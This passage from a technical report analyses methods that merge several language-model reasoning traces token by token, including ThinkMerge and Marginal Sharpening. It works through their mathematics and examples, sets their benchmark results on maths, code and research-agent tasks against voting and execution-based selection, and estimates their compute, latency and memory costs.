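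There are still too many possible answers to go through, so they build the answer one token at a time. Let $y$ be the answer so far and $v$ a possible next token. The exact probability of $v$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{s=1}^{S} W_s(y)\; \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(v \mid q, r_i^{(s)}, y)\; C_s(yv)$$

and each term has three factors:

- $W_s(y)$ is the product of the probabilities that the traces in group $s$ gave to the answer so far. The software can update it after every token.
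- The middle product is the support for $v$ itself, which comes from the model's current predictions.
- $C_s(yv)$ is the chance that K separate runs, continuing from $y$ and $v$, would all write the same ending. Computing it means adding up over every possible ending.

Arzhantsev and colleagues treat $C_s$, which they call the continuation normalizer, as equal for all tokens and groups, so it drops out. Their method, Marginal Sharpening, then draws the next token using the remaining terms.

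### What the missing factor does

The missing factor accounts for where a token leads, since a token can have good support now and lead to an answer that the traces don't support. In a small example with GPT-2, Chan and colleagues multiplied the predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who fit both. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to endings like "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely next token for either prompt, so it scores well at the first step, even though "a great guy." isn't a likely answer to either.

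One experiment scored 200 completions in two ways and compared the scores with those from a prompt that asked directly for a favourite physicist and author. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave a correlation of 0.958. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave 0.090, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Chan and colleagues correct for this with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several partial answers at once. At each step, every partial answer gets a weight that depends on how well the contexts agree about the next token. In the three-token example, the chance that both traces produce the same token is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.39 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 9%. Partial answers with low agreement at many steps lose weight, and the software occasionally replaces them with copies of those with higher weights.

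Arzhantsev and colleagues used a version of this correction to check whether the missing factor matters. They ran Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6 with K = 4, once with the plain token rule and once with eight partial answers. For 62 problems, both settings produced a program. The two programs were identical for 41 of these problems, differed only in variable names or imports for 15, and had the same logic on manual review for the remaining 6.

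The check is reassuring but limited, because the correction can only choose among the eight partial answers that the token rule has already proposed. If the rule almost never proposes the better opening, the correction can't find it. The 62 problems may also be easier than the rest, because a run that uses up its token limit produces no program. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of prompts or pairs of models, and found that better approximations mostly went with higher accuracy when the rule was a product. After a long reasoning trace, though, the model's predictions of what comes next are usually much more certain than GPT-2's were in the favourite-physicist example.

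For programs, dropping the factor may help. Suppose a group has two traces, and two openings have equal support. The first opening can be finished in only one way, and the second in 100 equally likely ways, all correct. The chance that two runs write the same ending is 100% after the first opening and 100 × (1/100)², or 1%, after the second. The exact rule therefore gives the first opening 100 times the weight of the second, only because the second can be finished in more ways. The token rule gives them equal weight.

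The goal itself has a weakness, because the answer marginal belongs to an exact text and program aliasing therefore still applies. In the earlier example, with 1,000 correct texts at 0.06% each and one wrong text at 0.5%, K = 2 gives the correct texts a combined 94%, ignoring all other wrong programs. K = 4 gives them 17%, because the higher power favours the single most common text. Arzhantsev and colleagues present Marginal Sharpening as suitable for code because it needs no exact agreement between samples. The procedure does not need it, but the distribution it approximates still ranks exact texts. Another method is to score complete candidates, as *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) does for ARC, a set of visual puzzles. It multiplies the probabilities that a model gives a whole solution under altered versions of the same puzzle. No factor is missing, because each solution is finished,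 but the method can only choose among solutions it already has.

### How the two rules relate to each other and to voting

With a single group of traces (S = 1), the factor $W_s(y)$ is the same for every token and cancels. Marginal Sharpening then draws the next token with probability

$$q(v) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(v)}{\sum_{u}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(u)}$$

Marginal Sharpening with one group is logit averaging without the K-th root. It is exactly ThinkMerge at an answer temperature of 1/K, because dividing the averaged logits by 1/K multiplies them by K, which turns the average back into a sum. In the three-token example, B gets 84% instead of 62%. The temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, so if both methods always take the most probable token, they write the same answer from the same traces.

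The temperature may not matter much in practice. Wang and colleagues lowered it to 0.3, which is close to 1/K for K = 3 or 4 traces, and found no consistent gain on AIME 2025.

The opposite case, with groups of one trace (K = 1), averages the traces' probabilities, weighting each trace by how well it has predicted the answer so far. No factor is missing here, because the probabilities of a single run's possible endings add up to 1. This is equivalent to picking one trace at random and letting the model finish, which gives an ordinary sample, so the benefit must come from multiplying probabilities across traces.

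As K grows, the target $P_K$ concentrates on the answer with the highest marginal probability, which is also the answer majority voting returns with enough samples. But the token rules don't always reach this limit. With one group, adding traces brings the merged prediction closer to the average of the log-probabilities, and the answer with the highest average log-probability isn't always the one with the highest marginal probability.

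Suppose 60% of traces lead to 40, at odds of 1,000 to 1 over 31, and the other 40% lead to 31, at odds of a billion to 1 over 40. The marginal of 40 is about 60%, so majority voting returns it. Logit averaging averages the powers of ten in these odds, which gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 towards 40 and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 towards 31. It therefore favours 31 at odds of $10^{1.8}$, or 63 to 1, however many traces we add. Marginal Sharpening with one group favours 31 even more strongly. If all the traces were equally confident, both rules would agree with the vote.

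Using more groups helps because a group in which every trace leads to 40 gives that answer a probability of almost 1, which outweighs the mixed groups. With K = 4, about 13% of groups are like this, so eight groups include at least one about two thirds of the time. With K = 32, only about one group in 13 million is. Arzhantsev and colleagues compared several ways of dividing 32 traces into groups and found little difference in accuracy, so such one-sided confidence may be uncommon on the benchmarks they used.

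### An earlier version that used finished answers

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, merged predictions in much the same way a year before ThinkMerge, for models that don't write a separate reasoning trace. They sample K complete answers and build K prompts, each with the question, one of the sampled answers, and a request to answer the question again. The next token is the one with the highest total log-probability:

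$$\hat v = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log P(v \mid q, a_j, q, y)$$

Here $a_j$ is the sampled answer in prompt $j$ and $y$ is the new answer so far. The method appends the chosen token to all K contexts, as ThinkMerge does. It is logit averaging with greedy decoding, and the only real difference from ThinkMerge is that the contexts contain finished answers instead of reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues wanted more accurate factual writing. Statements that a model repeats across many samples are more often true than those it makes only once, so they looked for a new answer that was consistent with all the samples and also read well. Checking every statement against every sample would take many model calls, so they assumed that the probability of a new answer, given an old one in the prompt, reflects how well the two agree. This is plausible because models tend to repeat text from their prompts.

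One prompt asked for five achievements of the computer scientist David Parnas. Greedy decoding gave five statements, three of them false. The merged answer gave five true statements, worded differently from the samples. An invented achievement that appears in only one sample has a high probability in that sample's context and a low one in the others, so the product suppresses it. If most samples contain the same false claim, the product strengthens it, as a vote would.

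Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the language of merged and greedy answers. It rated 73% to 83% of the pairs as ties, depending on the model tested, so merging doesn't seem to produce awkward text. But those answers were about a sentence long, and a program has to stay consistent over many lines. Their experiments included texts of over a thousand tokens, but no code.

Lists of achievements are also easier to combine than programs, because true statements from different samples can usually go in the same list, while parts of different programs often don't work together.

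### One trace can block a token

Since logit averaging multiplies probabilities, a single trace can outweigh many others. Suppose the model gives the right token 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 after each of seven traces, but after an eighth it gives the right token a billionth and the wrong one nearly 1. The seven traces multiply the odds for the right token to 9⁷, or about 4.8 million to 1, but the eighth multiplies the odds against it by a billion. Logit averaging gives the wrong token about 66%, while probability averaging would have given the right token 79%.

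In theory, the softmax function never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the block is never absolute. But computers can round very small probabilities down to zero, so *Grounded Decoding* merges predictions in a more precise number format than the model uses.

Blocking can be useful when the trace that blocks a token is right, for example because it alone contains the observation that a method would be too slow. In Chan and colleagues' tests, which mostly combined two prompts, the best rule overall took the minimum of the probabilities, which lets each prompt block tokens even more strongly. With two reasonably good members, a token to which one of them gives almost no probability is often wrong, but with eight traces there are more chances that at least one is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues report that merging many runs of a small research agent "washes out" the good ones.

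The predictions from different contexts also aren't independent. *Grounded Decoding* notes that one model's errors under two prompts are usually correlated. If all K traces contain the same misconception, multiplying their predictions makes the merged answer more certain but no more likely to be right.

### Traces that plan different programs

Two traces can each lead to a correct program whose parts don't fit together. Here are two ways to finish the function that finds the second-largest distinct number:

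```python
# plan of trace 1
s = sorted(set(xs))
return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None

# plan of trace 2
s = sorted(xs)
i = len(s) - 2
while i >= 0 and s[i] == s[-1]:
    i -= 1
return s[i] if i >= 0 else None
```

The first solution removes duplicates before sorting. The second keeps them and steps backwards past any copies of the maximum. Both begin with `s = sorted(`, so they first differ at the next token. Suppose trace 1 gives `set` a probability of 0.85 and `xs` 0.15, while trace 2 gives `set` 0.01 and `xs` 0.99. Averaging the logits then gives `xs` a probability of 0.81.

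The duplicates are now still in the list, and only the plan of trace 2 deals with them. On the next line, suppose trace 1 gives `return` 0.70 and `i` 0.05, and trace 2 gives `return` 0.10 and `i` 0.60. The geometric means are 0.26 and 0.17, so `return` wins. If the rest of that line follows trace 1, the result is

```python
s = sorted(xs)
return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

The merged program returns 5 on [3, 5, 5], the same mistake as in program 4 at the start of this report. Merging produced a wrong program even though each trace contained a plan for a correct one. Probability averaging would have made the same two choices. A selector couldn't have made this mistake, since it would have returned one of the two programs whole.

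The model can avoid this error. After trace 1, it reads a line of code that doesn't match that trace's plan, and it may notice and remove the duplicates later. Much depends on whether the model follows the code or the reasoning when they conflict. If it follows the code, the answer stays consistent, but a trace with a different plan contributes little after the first few lines. If it follows the reasoning, that trace keeps pushing the answer towards a different program from the others. Plans are more likely to differ when there are more traces, which may be one reason why Wang and colleagues usually got their best programming results with only two.

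### The first few tokens decide a lot

Many answers open with a standard sentence, some imports and the first line of a function. The predictions hardly differ there, so merging them changes little. The traces mainly affect the result at the few positions where the predictions differ, and the token chosen at the first of these can determine which algorithm all K contexts have to continue.

If the software draws tokens at random, it can pick one that the traces don't favor. In the three-token example, logit averaging gives B a probability of 62%, so the software picks another token 38% of the time, and every context must then continue from that token. An answer temperature of 1/K lowers this chance to 16% for two traces. Neither method can change a token once it is in the answer.

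The group weights in Marginal Sharpening don't solve this problem, because they also depend on the tokens already written. Suppose one group gives each of the first three contested tokens a tenth of the probability that another group gives them. Its weight is then a thousandth of the other group's, so it has almost no influence on the rest of the answer. This weighting is correct if the opening is good, but if the opening is a mistake, it reduces the influence of the groups that gave that mistake a low probability.

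## Does combining token by token improve code and research agents?

ThinkMerge writes one answer by averaging the logits of several reasoning traces. It is meant for open-ended tasks, but Wang and colleagues also tried it on closed-answer tasks, where an ordinary vote is an alternative.

### Short answers

They ran three models on AIME 2025 with 2, 4 or 8 traces per question, five times each. The third model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The percentages of correct answers were:

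| Model | Traces | Majority vote | Logit averaging | Probability averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 62.0 |
| | 4 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |
| | 8 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| | 4 | 73.3 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| | 8 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 2 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| | 4 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 32.7 |
| | 8 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 34.0 |

Logit averaging beat the vote in six of the nine rows, including all three with two traces. When two answers differ, the vote has to pick one at random, so on average it is exactly as accurate as a single sample. With four or eight traces, each method won three times. Scores varied between repetitions, with standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points, so a 4-point lead means little.

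Results on GPQA Diamond were similar. Logit averaging was ahead for all three models with two traces, and the vote was ahead in three or four of the six settings with more traces. The count is uncertain because the paper's main results list Qwen3-14B with four traces at 63.0% for the vote and 64.0% for logit averaging, while its appendix swaps the two scores.

Probability averaging came last in every row. This fits the previous section's argument that averaging probabilities and then sampling should be about as accurate as one run. Based on the two-trace vote, one run scores roughly 63%, 71% and 41% for the three models. Probability averaging scored about the same or slightly lower for the two Qwen3 models, however many traces it used. It scored much lower for the distilled model, which the argument doesn't explain.

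When both methods used only the shortest 2, 4 or 8 of 64 traces, the vote beat merging in 15 of the 18 comparisons on the two benchmarks, by about 2 points on average, and lost in two. Keeping the shortest traces also helped by itself. For Qwen3-4B on AIME, a vote over the two shortest traces scored 70.7%, against 63.3% for two ordinary traces. A vote over two traces can't gain anything from combining them, so the difference must come from the choice of traces.

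### Code

On LiveCodeBench v5, Wang and colleagues compared ThinkMerge with a single sample from each of five models. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | One sample | Merge 2 | Merge 4 | Merge 8 | Merge shortest 2 of 64 | Shortest 4 | Shortest 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
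| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 69.3 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Average | 56.6 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 57.3 | 57.6 |

Merging beat the single sample in 18 of the 30 settings and lost in the other 12. Merging all eight of a model's traces improved only DeepCoder and Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder is an odd case because the paper calls it a non-reasoning model, so it isn't obvious what there was to merge.

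The paper's abstract reports a larger gain, from the best of six settings. DeepCoder's score on the hard problems rose from 20.69% to 28.97%. The reported percentages fit a set of 329 problems, 145 of them hard, so DeepCoder solved 12 more hard problems, 42 instead of 30.

The gain of 12 problems may not hold up in a second run, because the code scores, unlike those for AIME, are consistent with a single pass over the problems. If DeepCoder had the same chance on every hard problem, its score would vary by about 5 problems from run to run. The difference between two scores would vary by about 7 (one standard error), so the gain would be about 1.6 standard errors. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes scores steadier. For example, if DeepCoder always solved 6 of the hard problems, never solved 91 and had an even chance on the other 48, the difference would vary by about 5, and the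 gain would be about 2.4 standard errors.

Even the second figure is too high, because it comes from the best of six settings, whose score was partly luck. All six beat the single sample, by 5 to 12 problems, and I'd take the average gain of about 8 as the better estimate. But all six were compared with the same baseline run, so if DeepCoder happened to do badly on that run, all six gains are too high.

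The other headline gain is for Qwen3-8B, which solved 46 hard problems when two traces were merged, up from 35. It also solved three fewer medium problems in the same setting. Its net gain on the whole benchmark was 8 problems out of 329, or 2.4 percentage points, and the standard error of such a difference is up to about 4 points.

In the "shortest" columns, merging the two shortest traces gave the best average, 58.8%, but the model had to write 64 traces first, and the comparison is with a model that wrote one. On AIME, the shortest traces led to better answers even before merging. The same might be true of code. Having the model write an ordinary program after the single shortest trace would test this, but the paper doesn't include that test. Choosing short traces also excludes any that hit the length limit before finishing.

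### Research agents

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds, reasons about it and searches again, until it is ready to answer. Wang and colleagues ran WebSailor, an open agent that comes in three sizes, up to eight times per question, then merged the runs while writing the final answer. The benchmarks were GAIA (103 questions that need several steps and tools), xbench-DeepSearch (professional-style searches) and BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, in English (200 questions) and Chinese (289). The percentages of correct answers were:

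| Benchmark | Agent | One run | Merge 2 | Merge 4 | Merge 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 3B | 32.2 | 33.5 | 15.0 | 5.3 |
| | 7B | 35.5 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 36.9 |
| | 32B | 46.6 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 3B | 26.4 | 26.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| | 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| | 32B | 50.4 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| BrowseComp, English | 3B | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| | 7B | 6.3 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
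| | 32B | 11.8 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 3B | 8.7 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| | 7B | 14.0 | 21.5 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| | 32B | 22.0 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 27.3 |

This is better evidence than the code results. For the two larger agents, merging beat a single run in 22 of 24 settings. Some gains are small, such as the 32B agent's best GAIA score, which is only 5 questions above its single run. But the 7B agent answered about 31 more questions correctly on the Chinese BrowseComp when it merged four runs, a gain of about four standard errors.

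Merging eight runs of the 3B agent answered only 5.3% of the GAIA questions correctly, whereas picking one of the eight at random would get 32.2% right. Wang and colleagues attribute this collapse to "garbage in, garbage out", since a small agent produces many poor runs. I don't think that can be the whole story, because merging must have produced wrong answers to questions that many of the single runs got right.

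Logit averaging can do this when the runs disagree, because the token it selects may not be the most likely one in any run. If eight runs end with eight different names, each name may be very improbable in the other seven runs. A vague opening that is only somewhat improbable in all eight can then win, and the rest of the answer follows from it. This would also explain why combining two runs did no harm and combining eight did the most, but it is a guess that reading the merged answers would settle.

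The table doesn't include majority voting. Wang and colleagues say voting is ill-defined for these benchmarks, but most of the questions have short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, and other researchers do use voting on them. *Explore Before Committing* (2026), for example, uses a vote over answers as a baseline wherever the answers can be compared, and its benchmarks include the Chinese BrowseComp.

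The missing baseline may not have been a strong one. *FineVerify* (2026) reports these results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini:

| Benchmark | One run | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 49.5 | 49.5 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | 70.5 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 45.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| GAIA-Search | 76.6 | 78.1 | 76.6 | 75.0 |

A plain vote added at most 1.5 points for GPT-5-mini, with confidence intervals of 6 to 11 points on either side. If WebSailor's runs behave similarly, the 7B agent's gains of 6 to 11 points are more than a vote would have given. But the two use different models and search systems, so this is only a hint.

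Voting may be weak here because one run can find the page with the answer while the others miss it, leaving the correct answer in the minority. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) notes this about GAIA. Its method, which combines the agents' whole runs and not just their final answers, beat majority voting on 8 of 9 datasets, all except MedQA, a multiple-choice test. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has an agent read all the runs, and describes cases where the agent correctly picked a minority answer or reached the right answer from runs that were all wrong. ThinkMerge also uses every run's evidence, but the model never reads two runs together, so it can't compare them.

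### Marginal Sharpening and runs that never finish

Arzhantsev and colleagues did compare merging with a vote. They tested Marginal Sharpening, which multiplies the traces' predictions in groups, with 32 traces in total (eight groups of four in the results below). With at most 8,192 tokens for the trace and answer together, Qwen3-8B scored 84.5% on MATH-500 with one sample, 93.2% with a vote over 32 and 92.8% with Marginal Sharpening. On LiveCodeBench v6, it scored 29.6% with one sample, 30.9% with the vote and 34.9% with Marginal Sharpening.

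So merging roughly equals the vote on mathematics and beats it on code, but the vote is a weak baseline on code because it treats programs as agreeing only if they are identical. The percentages fit a set of 175 problems, which would mean merging solved 61 and the vote 54. That difference is about one standard error, but the lead was 3.5 to 4 points for each of the three model sizes, which makes it more believable.

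Part of the gain may come from having more chances to finish. Qwen3 models think at length, and a run that reaches the token limit while still thinking returns no answer and counts as wrong. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that turning on thinking made Qwen3 models worse on three of six datasets, mostly because they often hit the limit before answering. With 32 traces, some will probably finish even if most don't. A method that uses the finished ones then looks much better than a single sample, even if combining information across traces doesn't help.

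Arzhantsev and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with shorter limits:

| Benchmark | Token limit | One sample | Vote over 32 | Merge 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 28.5 | 60.2 | 52.8 |
| | 4,096 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 76.8 |
| | 8,192 | 84.5 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 2,048 | 57.9 | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| | 4,096 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| | 8,192 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 2,048 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 12.0 |
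| | 4,096 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| | 8,192 | 29.6 | 30.9 | 34.9 |

On MATH-500, a single sample is correct 28.5% of the time with the shortest limit, 2,048 tokens, and 84.5% with the longest. The model and the problems are the same, so most of the failures at the shortest limit must be unfinished runs. As the limit rises and more runs finish, the gain from merging shrinks from 24 points to 14 and then 8 on MATH-500, and from 13 points to 6 and then 2 on HumanEval+.

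Going from 4 traces to 32 raised Qwen3-4B's HumanEval+ score from 31.7% to 51.2% with a 2,048-token limit and from 69.5% to 82.9% with a 4,096-token limit. With an 8,192-token limit, the score stayed at 91.5%. Extra traces helped a lot while the limit was cutting runs off, but they didn't help on this benchmark once most runs could finish.

LiveCodeBench is an exception to the pattern, because the gain there grew from 2.5 points to between 5 and 6. But its problems are harder, and 8,192 tokens are probably still too few. In the previous section's check of the token rule, Qwen3-8B produced a program for only 62 problems. If that check covered all 175, the model produced no program for the other 113. A single sample solves about 52 of the 175, so if merging did at least as well, at least about 52 of the 62 programs were correct. Most failures on this benchmark therefore happened because the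 model produced no program.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, provide the most direct measurement. They tested Marginal Sharpening again on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they separated the rescue of unfinished runs from the merging. The rescue is simple: reserve some tokens for the answer, and when a trace reaches its limit, insert the marker that ends the thinking so that the model has to answer. With Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the percentages of correct answers were:

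| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 55.6 |
| One sample, with the rescue | 67.8 |
| Marginal Sharpening, with the rescue | 71.7 |
| Their own method, with the rescue | 77.2 |

Marginal Sharpening scores 16 points higher than an ordinary sample, and the rescue alone accounts for 12 of those points, or three quarters. Averaging over 32 answers per problem gives a steadier estimate of 66.5% for the second row, which lowers the rescue's share to about two thirds. Merging itself adds 4 or 5 points.

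We can't assume the same share holds for code, because nobody has run that test there. The vote gives a rough estimate. If it ignores runs that wrote no program, it is close to a random choice among the finished programs, so its gain over one sample is the value of rescuing those runs. On LiveCodeBench at 8,192 tokens, that gain is only 1.3 of the 5.3 points. If the vote instead counts those runs as all giving the same empty answer, that answer often wins and the estimate is far too low.

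### Two traces or thirty-two?

The two papers give opposite advice about code. Wang and colleagues found that two traces usually worked best and that more did harm, while Arzhantsev and colleagues got their best results with 32. Both tested Qwen3-8B:

| | ThinkMerge | Marginal Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | LiveCodeBench v5, 329 problems | LiveCodeBench v6, 175 problems |
| Token limit | 32,768 | 8,192 |
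| One sample | 57.1 | 29.6 |
| Merged | 59.6 with 2 traces, 56.5 with 4, 53.2 with 8 | 34.3 with 32 in one group, 34.9 with 32 in eight groups |

The token limit could explain most of this. Suppose that a trace finishes within the limit 10% of the time. The chance that at least two traces finish is then 1% with two traces and 84% with 32. When the limit is tight, adding traces therefore means that more problems have at least two finished traces to merge. When it is generous, nearly every trace finishes, and the extra ones mostly add plans that conflict with the first. This account fits the finding that it hardly mattered how Arzhantsev and colleagues divided their 32 traces, since every division contains the same number of finished traces.

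Marginal Sharpening also chooses tokens less randomly as a group grows, while ThinkMerge's choice stays about as random with eight traces as with two. One unlucky token can break a long program, so a lower answer temperature might help ThinkMerge more on code than it did on AIME, where only a single number counts.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. With eight traces, Qwen3-8B fell from 57.1% to 53.2%, a difference of 13 problems, which is about one standard error if we treat all the problems as equally hard.

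### The tests nobody has run

Neither paper compares merging with running the programs, though both present code as the case where voting fails. Results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking allow a rough comparison. ThinkMerge's best result with this model on LiveCodeBench v5 was 64.1%, against 63.5% for one sample, a difference of two problems. On v6, Launer and colleagues found that execution-based selection among 64 candidates from the same model raised accuracy from 37.7% to about 53%. Even the embedding method of Jiang and colleagues, which doesn't run the programs, reached 48.1%.

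The conditions favoured execution, which may explain part of its large lead. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs and eight times as many candidates as ThinkMerge's largest ordinary setting. Their token limit was 16,384, half of ThinkMerge's, so some of their gain may also come from skipping runs that never produced a program.

Tests on stronger models are missing too. The largest model in any of these merging experiments has about 32 billion parameters, and the newest test, by Wang, Deng and colleagues in October 2026, used models of up to 8 billion. There, Marginal Sharpening beat a single sample in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, including gains of 3 to 5 points on HumanEval. But the test didn't compare it with a vote, and the single samples didn't get the rescue.

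Results from their own method suggest that combining token by token may not be the important part. In the method's simplest version, the model writes 32 complete answers, each after one of 16 traces. The software then computes how probable each answer is after each of the 16 traces and favours the answers with the highest average. This version only returns answers that the model wrote in one piece, yet it scored 76.9% on the AIME problems, 5 points above Marginal Sharpening. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 82.8% of the problems, so the method closed about 64% of the gap between picking an answer at random and picking a correct one whenever there was one.

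To measure what merging does for code, an experiment would have to give every method the same traces, limit and rescue. It would compare a merged program, the program chosen by execution on model-written inputs, and a program picked at random from those that finished. The random pick would take almost no extra work, and it would show how much of the gain comes from the rescue alone.

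## What does each method require, and what does it cost?

Every method of combining samples must first generate them. If a model writes a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens and then an answer of 500 tokens, majority voting over eight samples requires 8 × 10,500 = 84,000 tokens. Counting the votes takes almost no additional compute.

Merging token by token produces one answer instead of eight, but it takes as many predictions as writing eight separate answers. The model has to predict each token of the answer after each of the eight traces, so a 500-token answer takes 4,000 predictions. With the 80,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is again 84,000. The standard implementation of ThinkMerge, from Wang and colleagues, also processes all eight traces a second time. Because the traces have different lengths, the software pads them to the same length and feeds them back to the model before it starts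 the answer, which adds about 80,000 input tokens.

Reading is cheaper than writing because a model can process an existing text all at once, while it has to write new text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues call the overhead negligible. API prices suggest that it is small but not negligible. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, that OpenAI model costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. OpenAI doesn't sell ThinkMerge at these prices, but we can use them as a rough measure of computation:

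| Method | Tokens predicted | Tokens read again | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10,500 | 0 | $0.53 |
| Vote over 8 samples | 84,000 | 0 | $4.20 |
| Merge 2 traces | 21,000 | 20,000 | $1.25 |
| Merge 8 traces | 84,000 | 80,000 | $5.00 |
| Merge the shortest 2 of 64 traces | 641,000 | under 20,000 | $32 |

Merging eight traces takes about a fifth more compute than voting. Merging the shortest two of 64 traces takes about 60 times as much compute as one sample, for an average gain of about two points on LiveCodeBench.

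The cost of selecting a candidate also varies widely. A judge that reads eight 500-token answers in one prompt reads 4,000 tokens, which costs about 4 cents at these prices, plus the cost of whatever it writes. Comparing candidates in pairs gets expensive faster. The patch selector of Sunkaraneni and colleagues makes five critic calls per patch and two judge calls per pair, so eight patches take 40 + 56 = 96 calls if the critics reject none of them. If each call wrote 1,000 tokens, selection would cost more than the eight samples in our example. Selection adds relatively little to the cost of a coding agent that already makes many calls. Kozuchi made a median of 490 model calls per run, so eight runs take nearly 4,000 calls before the 96 for selection.

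Running programs uses processor time instead of tokens. Testing eight programs on 50 inputs takes 400 runs, most of which finish in a fraction of a second. But a program stuck in an endless loop runs until the time limit on every input, so with a five-second limit, one such program takes 250 seconds.

When the prompt is long, the samples can share part of the cost of reading it. Suppose eight runs begin by reading the same 50,000 tokens of code. At full price this costs $4.00, almost as much as their combined output. Many providers can store the work of reading a shared prompt and reuse it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives the price of storing a prompt as 1.25 times the normal reading price, and Artificial Analysis' average price for GPT-6 Astra implies that reusing one costs about $1 per million tokens. At those rates, reading the code would cost about $0.63 for the first run and about $0.35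 in total for the other seven.

### Waiting time and memory

A vote or merge that uses all eight parallel runs has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose the eight traces are 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 8,000, 9,000, 11,000, 15,000 and 20,000 tokens long, an average of 10,000. If the server generates 100 tokens per second for each trace, the average trace takes 100 seconds, but the vote or merge has to wait 200 seconds for the longest.

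Wang and colleagues' early-start variant begins the answer as soon as K traces are ready. With K = 4, the answer in this example can start after 80 seconds. If the software then stops the other four traces, it also saves 23,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, starting early changed the accuracy of merging by at most 1.3 points across nine settings. A vote can also stop early once five of the eight answers agree, because the other three can't change the result.

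The variant that picks the shortest traces instead waits for all 64 to finish. This seems unnecessary if the server can run all 64 at the same speed, since the two shortest traces are then the first two to finish. If the second one ends at 4,000 tokens, stopping the rest then would limit the total to 256,000 tokens (64 × 4,000) instead of 640,000, and the wait would be 40 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also built a version of ThinkMerge that avoids reading the traces twice. It generates all the traces in step, and each finished trace produces empty tokens until the longest one ends. The model ignores these tokens. In our example, this takes 8 × 20,000 = 160,000 steps, half of them empty, so reading the traces twice is usually more efficient.

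Memory is a more serious constraint. While it writes, a model stores some numbers for each token in its context so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, it needs about 147 kilobytes per token, or about 12 gigabytes for eight contexts of 10,500 tokens. A merge needs all eight contexts in memory at every token of the answer, whereas a vote can run the eight samples one after another or on different machines. The 32 traces that Marginal Sharpening uses would take about 50 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues point out that merging only two traces, which usually worked best for code, keeps memory and computation manageable.

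Arzhantsev and colleagues report running times for Marginal Sharpening, but they compare it with power sampling, the older method that favours complete outputs with a high probability. They ran both with Qwen3-4B on HumanEval+, using a single Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres. The times per problem were:

| Token limit | Marginal Sharpening | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 45 seconds | 9 minutes |
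| 4,096 | 1.31 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 8,192 | 3 minutes | 115 minutes |

Power sampling is slow because it repeatedly rewrites parts of the same output, so the number of tokens it generates grows with the square of the length. Consistent with this, each doubling of the length limit made power sampling take about 3.6 times as long and Marginal Sharpening about twice as long. With the larger Qwen3-8B, power sampling needed more than four hours per problem, so the researchers gave up on it.

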